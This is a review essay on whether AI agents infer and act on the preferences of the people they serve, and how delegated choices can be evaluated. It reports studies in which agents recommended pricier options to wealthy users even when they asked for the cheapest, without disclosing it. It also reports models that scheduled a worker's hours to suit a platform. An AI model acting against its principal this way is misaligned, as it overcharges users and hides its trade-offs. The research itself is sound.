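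Van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) explain in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, a summary of work by Qiu and colleagues, that untrained models often fall back on simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest option. That assumption is useless for the simulated users, because as many of them prefer high fares as low ones. It works much better for real people. When Qiu and colleagues had 500 participants choose flights for themselves, the untrained models predicted their choices well after a single round but did not improve with further rounds. The researchers attribute this to people's predictable tastes. An agent could therefore score well in a test on ordinary customers without learning anything about any of them, and it would still choose the cheap flight for a traveller who pays for comfort.

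### Newer models

These models are old by late 2026 standards, and Gemini 1.5 Pro dates from 2024. In *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization*, Hwang, Mitra and colleagues (2026) gave the flight task to three small open models from more recent families, two versions of Qwen3.5 and one of Gemma 4. Without special training, the models were right 40% to 42% of the time in the final round. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points when the models wrote down hypotheses about the user, rated their confidence in each, and revised the list as they saw more choices. With special training, the best model reached 76%. At least among small models, newer ones still make little use of this kind of evidence without such training.

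Nobody seems to have published a leading 2026 model's score on this task. Such a model might do much better, since Ellis and Huang found Claude Opus 4.5 used people's choices between gambles about as well as an economic model did. But that economic model represented each person with a single number, whereas the flight task has four unknown weights.

Recent models are much better with preferences that a user states outright. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) tested 19 models on travel bookings in which a simulated traveller reveals her preferences during a conversation. Only 2.0% of the choices that models recorded after their first reply were wrong, compared with 18 of the 50 they recorded in the first reply. GPT-5.5 made 19 of those 50 early choices and got 11 wrong. In one case it settled on a $280 Southwest flight before the traveller had stated any preference, and she then objected that she wanted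 American Airlines and lounge access. GPT-5.5 could mostly use the preferences it heard, but it sometimes chose before hearing them. Across the six versions of each conversation, 66 of its 77 wrong choices were early ones.

### Why guesses taught more than right answers

Qiu and colleagues also tried to train the skill into three open models, using example conversations of two kinds. In *oracle teaching*, the assistant in the examples already knew the user's preferences and always recommended the right flight. In *Bayesian teaching*, the examples came from the Bayesian assistant, which often guessed wrong in the early rounds. The wrong guesses turned out to be the better lessons:

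| Model, after five rounds | Untrained | Oracle teaching | Bayesian teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

Qiu and colleagues had expected this, because copying the Bayesian assistant's guesses should teach a model to stay uncertain and revise its beliefs. They tested two other explanations for the advantage and rejected both.

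Right answers can be confusing to learn from, as the errand shows. Suppose a model trains on the records of thousands of aunts, each of whom once took A over B and now has to choose among A, B and C. If every weighting that fits that choice is equally common, the right answer is A for 23 aunts in 32 and C for the other nine. The records are identical, so the model can't use them to work out which aunts want C, and it may pick up accidental patterns in trying to reproduce the difference. The Bayesian assistant would recommend A to all of them. A model that copies it always sees the same answer follow the same evidence, which makes the connection easier to learn. With enough examples, a model should also learn from the right answers that A is the best bet, so the advantage of Bayesian teaching may shrink as the training data grows.

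The training carried over to tasks that the models had not practised. When recommending hotels that differed in price, rating, amenities and distance from the centre, Gemma was right 37% of the time without training, 53% after oracle teaching and 66% after Bayesian teaching. On a shopping task with real products, the figures were 54%, 61% and 73%.

With the 500 human participants, the models that had learned from the Bayesian assistant did better than the assistant itself. People's choices did not always match their stated preferences. The assistant checks only whether a set of preferences is compatible with each choice, so one careless choice can make it discard the right set. The trained models handled such mistakes better.

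### Beliefs inside the trained models

A model could imitate the Bayesian assistant's answers without forming similar beliefs about the user. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, examined the internals of Qiu and colleagues' models to see whether this was happening, concentrating on Gemma 2 9B. The model trained on guesses made the same recommendation as the Bayesian assistant 84% of the time and the one trained on right answers did so 69% of the time, while the untrained model was near chance.

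The researchers first trained simple decoders to estimate, from a model's internal activity, what the Bayesian assistant would believe about the user at that point. This worked for both trained models, most clearly in their middle layers, but not for the untrained model. It worked better for the model trained on guesses than for the other trained model.

Information can be present in a model without affecting its answers, so the researchers altered it to see whether the recommendations changed. They partly replaced the model's internal activity with a pattern typical of a user who, for example, strongly prefers low fares. If a model's recommendations depend on its beliefs about the user, they should change when the new belief implies a different flight and stay the same otherwise. The model trained on guesses responded correctly in 77% of cases, weighting the two kinds of case equally. The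 model trained on right answers scored 52%, close to chance. Inserting a random pattern of the same strength barely changed any recommendation. Editing a single layer at a single position had no effect, so the researchers had to alter eight layers and more than 30 positions in the text at once. They found that the model trained on guesses used its beliefs only partly.

In another test, Tsvilodub and colleagues used a formula to calculate the best flight from the beliefs they had decoded. This raised agreement with the Bayesian assistant from 84% to 86% for the model trained on guesses, and from 69% to 78% for the model trained on right answers. The second model therefore contained information about the user that its recommendations did not reflect. Its beliefs were also worse than the first model's. When the researchers inserted belief patterns from the first model, the second model's score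 on the interference test rose from 52% to 61%, still well short of 77%.

An agent may therefore fail because it hasn't worked out what the principal wants, or because it doesn't act on what it has worked out. Researchers can test for the second problem without examining the model's internals. Qiu and colleagues had the simulated user ask the model questions such as how much she cared about price, on a scale of 1 to 5, then used the answers to calculate the best flight. The calculated choice was generally more accurate than the model's own recommendation. An assistant running the aunt's errand could likewise write down its estimate of her weights and have a program add up the scores. She could then correct the estimate before the assistant booked anything.

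### The weights agents bring with them

When an agent has no evidence about its principal's priorities, it has to use its own. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested how language models choose among Amazon sellers of the same product, given details such as price, delivery time and customer ratings. With no guidance on what mattered, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B gave more weight to price than the other models did, and Mistral Nemo gave more weight to ratings. Two shoppers who sent the same request to different assistants could easily end up with different sellers.

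Instructions shifted these weights a good deal. When told to focus on price, GPT-4.1 Nano chose the cheapest seller 70% of the time, up from 48.4% without guidance. When told to focus on delivery time, it chose the fastest seller 69.3% of the time, up from 53.9%. The remaining 30% or so of choices are not necessarily mistakes, because a shopper who cares mostly about price might still pay a few pence more to avoid a badly rated seller. The models were small and are now dated.

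A larger experiment measured such weights more exactly. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop and had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash buy things from it. The models had to choose for someone who had named no requirements, judging what would suit a typical person. Each page showed eight products in two rows of four. The researchers created 500 versions of the page for each of eight kinds of product, randomly varying the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and badges.

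They then estimated each model's weights with the same kind of choice model that the nephew used on his aunt. Their estimates imply how much more a product could cost and still be equally attractive to the model if it had one of these advantages:

| Advantage | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rating 0.1 stars higher | 35% | 67% | 28% |
| Twice as many reviews | 19% | 37% | 17% |
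| An "Overall Pick" badge | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| A place in the top row, not the bottom | 113% | 91% | 17% |

The weights on ratings and reviews are priorities that a real shopper might have, though few people would pay two thirds more for a tenth of a star. On a real site, a high position on the page might suggest that a product is popular, but here positions were random and gave no information about the product. The models also sometimes chose a dominated option. When one product was rated 0.1 stars higher than several otherwise identical ones, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 28.7% of the time.

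The three models made almost no mistakes when the shopper specified a budget, a colour or a brand. Telling them to prioritise price also made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the badge, but telling them to ignore a product's position made little difference. The models Khan and colleagues tested also responded to instructions about price and speed. But when choosing news articles, they remained about as biased towards certain outlets after being told not to favour any source, and sometimes became more biased. It seems easier to give an agent a new priority than to remove one it already has.

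These weights may also change without warning. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top one. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran their own consumer-choice experiments in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* and also concluded that AI agents are strongly biased choosers.

### Dearer recommendations for wealthier users

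An agent that pays close attention to its user can serve her badly too. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) studied agents with access to a user's personal profile or email inbox. They invented 32 users, all named Alex, who differed in finances (well off or in trouble), employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Every user made the same requests, such as finding a flight to a meeting in Chicago, and the agent recommended five options from the same list of 200. They ran about 325,000 trials with 13 models, covering flights, health insurance and doctoral programmes in computer science.

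Eight of the models consistently recommended more expensive options to the wealthier users. The table shows the difference in average recommended price between the two groups when the agent could look up the full profile. The last column covers users who asked for the cheapest flight.

| Model | Flights | Insurance, per month | Flights, cheapest requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 | $20 |
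| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 | $208 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 | $21 |

GPT-5.5's gaps were $92 for flights and $122 for insurance, both smaller than GPT-5's. Newer and larger models were not reliably better, since Opus 4.8 had the largest effect of all 13 models.

A gap of this kind need not be a fault if the user expressed no wish about price. Wealth is some evidence of how a person weighs price against other things, because people with more money usually mind spending it less. A nephew with a rich aunt might reasonably guess that she would pay £50 more for a better chance of a working laptop. Priyanshu and colleagues accept that wealthier users might prefer what the agents recommended, and that their experiment can't show whether anyone was worse off. But they point out that the effect was lopsided. Compared with agents that knew nothing about the user, agents with access to personal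 information recommended insurance costing $172 a month more for wealthy users and only $14 a month less for poorer ones.

The guess is no longer justified once the user asks for the cheapest flight. Gemini 2.5 Flash still recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users who made this request, compared with $128 for poorer ones, although the list included one at $91. Each figure averages five recommendations, so even a perfect agent's would have been above $91. The models rarely mentioned that they had weighed cost against anything else. With the same request, the gap between wealthy and poorer users was only about $20 for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5. Stating a maximum price in dollars brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Shimizu and colleagues' shopping agents also kept to stated price limits.

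Whether hiding information narrowed the gap depended on what was hidden. Blocking access to the user's finances shrank the gap for flights to between −$1 and $17, but blocking employment alone raised Opus 4.8's insurance gap from $284 to $317. Agents that saw no profile but could read the whole inbox still showed about a third of the original gap for flights, so a user who leaves her income out of her profile may not avoid the effect. All these results are for invented people at two financial extremes, and the gaps would probably be smaller among real users, most of whom fall in between.

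Priyanshu and colleagues call this behaviour "adversarial delegation", although they don't assume the agents have intentions. No seller was paying the agents or giving them instructions, so the more expensive recommendations may have come from a crude idea of what rich people like. Zhang and colleagues' experiment provides a clearer case of agents acting against their principal, since models in it gave a worker longer hours to suit a platform.

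### Telling the failures apart

In these experiments, an agent can reach the same bad recommendation in three ways. It may ignore the evidence about its principal, apply the same default weights to everyone, or infer her priorities correctly and then act against them. The first two often occur together, because an agent that ignores the evidence still has to choose somehow. Better training or a direct question helps an agent that can't learn from receipts, while one that understands them but still follows its default needs a separate calculation or a firm instruction. Giving more information to an agent that already infers her priorities correctly but acts against them could make things worse.

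To test whether an agent infers a principal's priorities or fills in its own, researchers could ask it to estimate her weights as well as recommend an option, and vary her weights and wealth independently. Suppose an assistant must choose a repairer for each of four aunts. Two care most about cost, with weights of 0.6 on cost, 0.2 on speed and 0.2 on likelihood. The other two care most about speed, with weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. One aunt in each pair is wealthy. The assistant sees each aunt's finances and enough of her past choices to work out her weights. The researchers shuffle the order of the repairers so that position can't favour any of them.

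| Failure | Estimated weights | Recommended repairer |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the evidence | Unrelated to the aunt's past choices | Unrelated to the aunt's past choices |
| Applying a fixed default | Right for each aunt | The same for every aunt |
| Acting against correct inferences | Right for each aunt | More expensive for the wealthy cost-minded aunt than for the other one |

The test works because once the assistant has correctly estimated that an aunt gives cost a weight of 0.6, knowing her wealth no longer helps it predict which repairer she would prefer. If it sends the poorer cost-minded aunt to A and the wealthy one to C, the wealthy aunt pays £50 more and ends up 1.8 points worse off. The researchers could then repeat the test with a commission from C, to see whether someone else's interest also influences the assistant's choice.

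An assistant's stated estimate might not match what drives its choices. With an open model, researchers could check this by altering its internal beliefs, as Tsvilodub and colleagues did. With a closed model, they could provide each aunt's exact weights and see whether the recommendations improve. If they do, the assistant had probably failed to infer the weights or to use its own estimate. If they don't, the researchers should also provide each repairer's total score, because the assistant may be getting the sum wrong, as most of Zhang and colleagues' models did when they had only the formula. If the assistant still picks the wrong repairer when given the totals, its choice depends on something other than the aunt's priorities.

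Each existing experiment covers part of this design. Qiu and colleagues varied what the user wanted but gave the models no reason to favour a more expensive flight. Priyanshu and colleagues varied the user's wealth and the wording of her request, but included no record of past choices that an agent could use to learn her weights. Allouah and colleagues varied the products but kept the shopper the same. To run the combined test on a leading 2026 model, researchers would need only simulated users, whose true weights they can set.

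## Whether the result can show that the principal was served

Researchers who invent a principal can score an agent's choice exactly because they set her weights themselves, but nobody can do that for the aunt. Suppose the nephew sent her laptop to C before he knew anything about her priorities. It came back working after five days, and she paid £110. She might still have been happier with A at £60, or he might have overlooked a cheaper shop that was just as good as C.

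There are four main ways to assess a finished errand. The aunt, or someone acting for her, can compare the result with an outside benchmark, calculate how far it might fall short of the best choice, look at how the agent's other errands turned out, or rely on her own opinion of it.

### Comparing the price with the market

Investors have precise benchmarks for their brokers. Perold (1988), in *The Implementation Shortfall*, compared an investor's real portfolio with a paper one, in which she gets every share she wants at the price that prevailed when she decided to trade, and pays no fees. The difference is the *implementation shortfall*. For a purchase, it is:

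implementation shortfall = shares bought × (price paid − decision price) + shares not bought × (final price − decision price) + fees

A broker often doesn't know when or why his client decided to trade, so he may instead use the *arrival price*, the market price when he receives her order. Another common benchmark is the *volume-weighted average price* (VWAP), the average price of all the shares traded that day.

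Suppose a client decides one evening to buy 1,000 shares, which closed at £10.00. The price is £10.10 when her broker receives the order the next morning, and it keeps rising. He buys the shares in stages at an average of £10.20, and the day's VWAP is £10.25.

| Benchmark | Price | Result for 1,000 shares, before fees |
|---|---|---|
| Decision price | £10.00 | £200 worse |
| Arrival price | £10.10 | £100 worse |
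| VWAP | £10.25 | £50 better |

The trade looks good against VWAP and bad against the other two. On a falling day it could be the other way round. If the broker had bought all the shares at once for £10.10 and the price had then dropped, bringing the VWAP to £9.90, he would have matched the arrival price and done £200 worse than VWAP.

*Measures of Implicit Trading Costs and Buy-Sell Asymmetry* (Hu, 2004) examined institutional trades and found that costs measured from the previous day's close mostly reflect market movements, which alone accounted for about 90% of their variation. The price paid relative to VWAP alone accounted for about 6%. Hu could therefore estimate the cost very accurately without knowing what the investor had paid. He concludes that pre-trade benchmarks are suitable for measuring what an investment strategy costs, and that VWAP is better for judging the broker.

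But VWAP can hide the effect of a broker's own trades on the price, as the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, warns in a summary of a trading experiment. In the extreme case, a broker who makes all the day's purchases pays exactly the VWAP, however far he has driven up the price. Implementation shortfall includes that increase. The fairer benchmark for the broker in the example therefore depends on whether his buying caused the rise, and we can't tell that from the prices alone.

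None of these benchmarks includes how much the client cares about speed. Implementation shortfall measures the cost of delay only by how much the price moved in the meantime. Suppose two clients each ask a broker to sell 1,000 shares, and the price stays at £10.00 all day. The first wants to sell before the company makes an announcement at noon, and the second doesn't mind waiting. If the broker sells both lots at three o'clock, he matches every benchmark for both clients, even though the first was exposed for three hours to a risk she wanted to avoid.

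Benchmarks for AI negotiators have the same gap. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compares agents that bargain over supply contracts with a theoretical equilibrium, which gives reference values for when the sides should agree, what kind of contract they should choose and how they should divide the gains. The researchers fixed the payoff the agents had to pursue, so they measured bargaining skill, not whether an agent understood its principal.

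A benchmark may also count gains that went to someone other than the principal, as the group scores in Zhu and colleagues' bargaining game did. When the AI made moves for some players, it also raised the other players' gains by 21.6%. That is good for the group, but it isn't evidence that an agent served its own principal.

The aunt could check whether £110 is a normal price for a laptop repair like C's. This might reveal that the shop had added the nephew's commission to her bill, but not that he had bought her the wrong kind of repair at a fair price.

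### How far the choice could have fallen short

Suppose the aunt now mentions that she would have preferred A to B. C could still have been the best choice for her, but if she cares only about cost, it fell 5 points short of the best option. So C's regret is between 0 and 5 points.

If every weighting that fits her remark is equally probable, there is only a 28% chance that C was best for her, and its average regret is 1.28 points. Yet the choice was defensible when her nephew made it because, with no information about her priorities, C had the highest average utility and the smallest maximum regret.

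He can narrow the range by asking her the most she would have paid for C when A cost £60. If she says £110 or more, C's regret is zero. If she says £90, C cost £20 more than it was worth to her, a regret of 1 point. If she says £60, she cares only about cost and lost £50, a regret of 5 points.

A range of regret proves that a choice was wrong only when its lower end is above zero. If the nephew had sent the laptop to B, her remark alone would have proved him wrong, though it wouldn't have shown by how much. It can't prove that C was the wrong choice, because it doesn't compare C with A.

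The range also doesn't reflect how much care he took. If he had picked A by tossing a coin, A's range would now be 0 to 3 points, which is better than C's.

These calculations are right only if the quotes are accurate and he didn't miss a better one. If he missed a shop that offered C's speed and reliability for £90, his aunt paid £20 too much whatever her weights are. If C really repairs only 70% of the laptops it receives, its utility with equal weights is 5.67 points instead of 6.33, which is below A's 6. To find out C's true success rate, he would need to know how its other repairs turned out.

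### Telling luck from judgement

Even if C's quote is accurate, one repair in ten will fail. If the aunt's laptop comes back dead, she was unlucky, but the failure doesn't make C a worse choice, because her nephew had already accounted for that risk. By the same reasoning, A would have been a bad choice for someone who cares only about the likelihood of a successful repair, even if A had fixed the laptop.

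A single result is more informative when the principal can't see what the agent knew. Suppose the aunt is equally likely to have either of two agents. One gets laptops working 90% of the time and the other 95%. A failed repair is twice as likely with the weaker agent, so it raises the probability that she has that agent from 50% to 67%. A successful repair lowers it only to 49%. Since most repairs succeed with either agent, she will usually learn almost nothing from one errand.

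Statisticians can calculate how many errands it would take to tell the two agents apart. A common standard is a test with a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If the agents' success rates are p₁ and p₂, each agent has to complete about this many errands:

number of errands = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

For rates of 90% and 95%, this is 7.84 × 0.1375 ÷ 0.0025, or about 430 errands per agent. At one repair every two years, the aunt would need about 860 years to test one agent.

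A company whose AI agents book thousands of repairs could collect enough results in days, but it would have to assign customers to agents at random. Otherwise, an agent that happened to get the most badly damaged laptops would have a worse record for that reason alone. Larger differences also take fewer errands to detect. About 30 errands per agent are enough to distinguish a 60% success rate from a 90% one.

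But a high success rate doesn't mean that an agent serves its customers well. An agent that sent everyone to C would have a better record than one that sent cost-minded customers to A, although those customers would be better off with the second agent. The company could also record prices and waiting times, but it would need to know each customer's weights to combine them into one score for her.

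Researchers can remove some of the luck by repeating the same errand, as Liu did with the scripted opponent in *SovereignNegotiation-Bench*. When the opponent is a language model, as in some other loyalty benchmarks, the result also depends on which model is used.

### Asking the people the agents served

In Project Deal, Anthropic had agents trade 69 employees' belongings, repeating the errands and also collecting the principals' own opinions. In December 2025, it ran four copies of the market at once, with the same people and items. In two copies, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then its leading model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. The agents never consulted their principals while bargaining. In the copy that counted, where every agent ran on Opus, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then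 exchanged the goods.

Across the four copies, 161 items sold more than once, so the researchers could compare prices for the same item. On average, Haiku agents sold an item for $2.68 less than Opus agents did and paid $2.45 more when buying, in a market where the median price was $12. A broken folding bike sold for $65 with an Opus seller and $38 with a Haiku seller. Anthropic notes that these gaps may be somewhat overstated, because Opus agents could have been better at finding good opportunities.

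The people the agents represented hardly noticed the difference. After the bargaining, they saw the results of all four copies of the market without knowing which was real. They rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05, and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one of the mixed markets and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the markets by everything they had bought and sold in each, 17 put the Opus result higher and 11 the Haiku result.

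Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents might not realise they are worse off. The fairness ratings are consistent with this, since a person looking at a single deal can't easily tell that another agent would have got her two or three dollars more. The rankings are harder to interpret, because someone could reasonably prefer the market in which her agent paid a little more but bought something she really wanted. The 11 people who preferred the Haiku result therefore weren't necessarily mistaken.

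Prices could also be a misleading measure of whether people got what they wanted. One participant had asked his agent to be nice to his colleagues and not to haggle, so a low selling price might mean that the agent had done as he asked. Another got a snowboard identical to one he already owned, and he could see at once that he didn't need it, even if the price was excellent.

Twenty-eight rankings are too few to show much. Even if 65% of people in general would prefer the Opus result, a test on 28 people would detect this less than a third of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would require about 85 people.

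The participants were also volunteers from Anthropic's staff, bargaining with colleagues and using $100 each from the company. They may trust Claude more than other people would, and they had little to lose. Only 61 of the 69 reached the ranking questions. Anthropic made both models, ran the market and analysed the data, and it benefits from evidence that a stronger model gets better deals. The finding that customers can't tell the difference is less convenient for it. Independent researchers need to test both findings with strangers who are spending their own money.

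### When somebody else has to answer for her

Sometimes the principal can't give an opinion. Suppose the aunt is unconscious in hospital and her nephew has to choose her treatment. The usual standard for relatives in this position is *substituted judgment*, which means making the decision the patient would have made. Afterwards, the rest of the family may assure him that he did what she would have wanted.

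*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a review by Shalowitz and colleagues, gives reason to doubt such assurances. It pooled 16 studies in which patients chose treatments for imaginary illnesses and their surrogates, mostly relatives, tried to predict their choices. Across 2,595 pairs, the surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had picked them for the role, or if the two had discussed the patient's wishes. Researchers have to use imaginary illnesses because, as *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* explains, there is no way to find out what patients want once they are incapacitated.

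High agreement can also make surrogates seem more insightful than they are. A study of imaginary strokes, also titled *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, found 76.5% agreement overall. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, surrogates were right 96% of the time. But nearly every patient wanted the drug and nearly every surrogate predicted this, so chance alone would have produced 95.1% agreement. Kappa, the share of the possible improvement over chance that surrogates achieved, was only 0.18 for this choice and about zero for one of the others.

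*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* makes the stronger claim that surrogates are no more reliable than chance. The 68% figure can't confirm this, because the agreement expected by chance depends on how often patients give the same answer.

Individual studies differ on whether talking helps. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists studies in which surrogates' accuracy ranged from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%. In one from 1994, surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate. In another, from 1997, surrogates were more accurate if they had listened to the patient talk about her values with a researcher. An aunt who explains what matters to her may therefore help her nephew more than the pooled result suggests.

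An agent's confidence is a weak guide to whether he knows his principal's wishes. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) studied 667 Swiss adults aged 50 or over who had answered questions about their partners' end-of-life wishes. More than 80% thought they knew these wishes rather well or very well. On average, participants gave exactly the same answer as their partner to 5.1 of 11 questions, and were right about whether something was important to their partner on 8.6. Those who said they knew their partner's wishes very well matched only 0.66 more answers exactly than those who said they knew little. Some couples may have filled in the questionnaire together, which would make people look more accurate than they are.

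A surrogate may also understand the patient's wishes but choose differently. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* suggests that some apparent errors arise because surrogates and patients differ in how much risk they will accept. For example, the nephew could know that his aunt wants to stay independent but refuse an operation that she would have risked.

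Some researchers hope that software could predict a patient's wishes instead. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes a proposal by Annette Rid and David Wendler to survey many people about their circumstances, values and treatment preferences, then use a statistical model to estimate what an incapacitated patient would probably want. According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, research has yet to show whether AI would predict patients' wishes better or worse than surrogates do. It also cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences unpredictably, which is a problem for any prediction based on earlier evidence.

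### Combining the evidence

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) recommends judging negotiating agents by their results, conduct and alignment together. In its bargaining game, agents that followed a statistical method gained the most, but other players often rejected their offers. That could harm a principal who has to deal with the same people again.

Judging whether the nephew served his aunt well in the laptop repair requires evidence about everything he could have got wrong, including the offers he found, the success rates he believed and her priorities. He could keep the four quotes and show them to her before the repair is finished, without revealing which he chose, and ask her to pick one and say the most she would have paid for C instead of A. Once she knows whether the repair worked, she may find it hard to judge his choice by what he knew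 when he made it.

Someone else could check other shops' prices to see whether he had missed a much better offer. They could also check C's claim to fix 90% of laptops against the results of its other customers. If the true rate were 70%, about two dozen repairs would usually be enough to show that the claim was too high.

If she picks C, and C's price is competitive and its record supports the quote, she has good reason to think he served her well, even if her laptop comes back dead. If she picks A and would have paid at most £90 for C, his choice cost her £20. Whether she should blame him depends on his conduct, such as whether he could have asked her first. Similarly, the law requires a broker to take sufficient steps, not to get the best price every time. Without her answer, the other checks could show only that he got a fair price from a reliable shop, which would also be true if she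 had wanted the cheap repair.

A company could run a similar check on its AI agents. Two agents would do the same errand for a random sample of users, and each user would choose between the results without knowing which agent produced them. An outside body should draw the sample and see the raw answers, since the company has an interest in the outcome. Even if 65% of users preferred one agent, the remaining 35% might be better off with the other. Repeating the comparison with the same users would show whether the 35% consistently preferred that agent or had simply liked one of its results.
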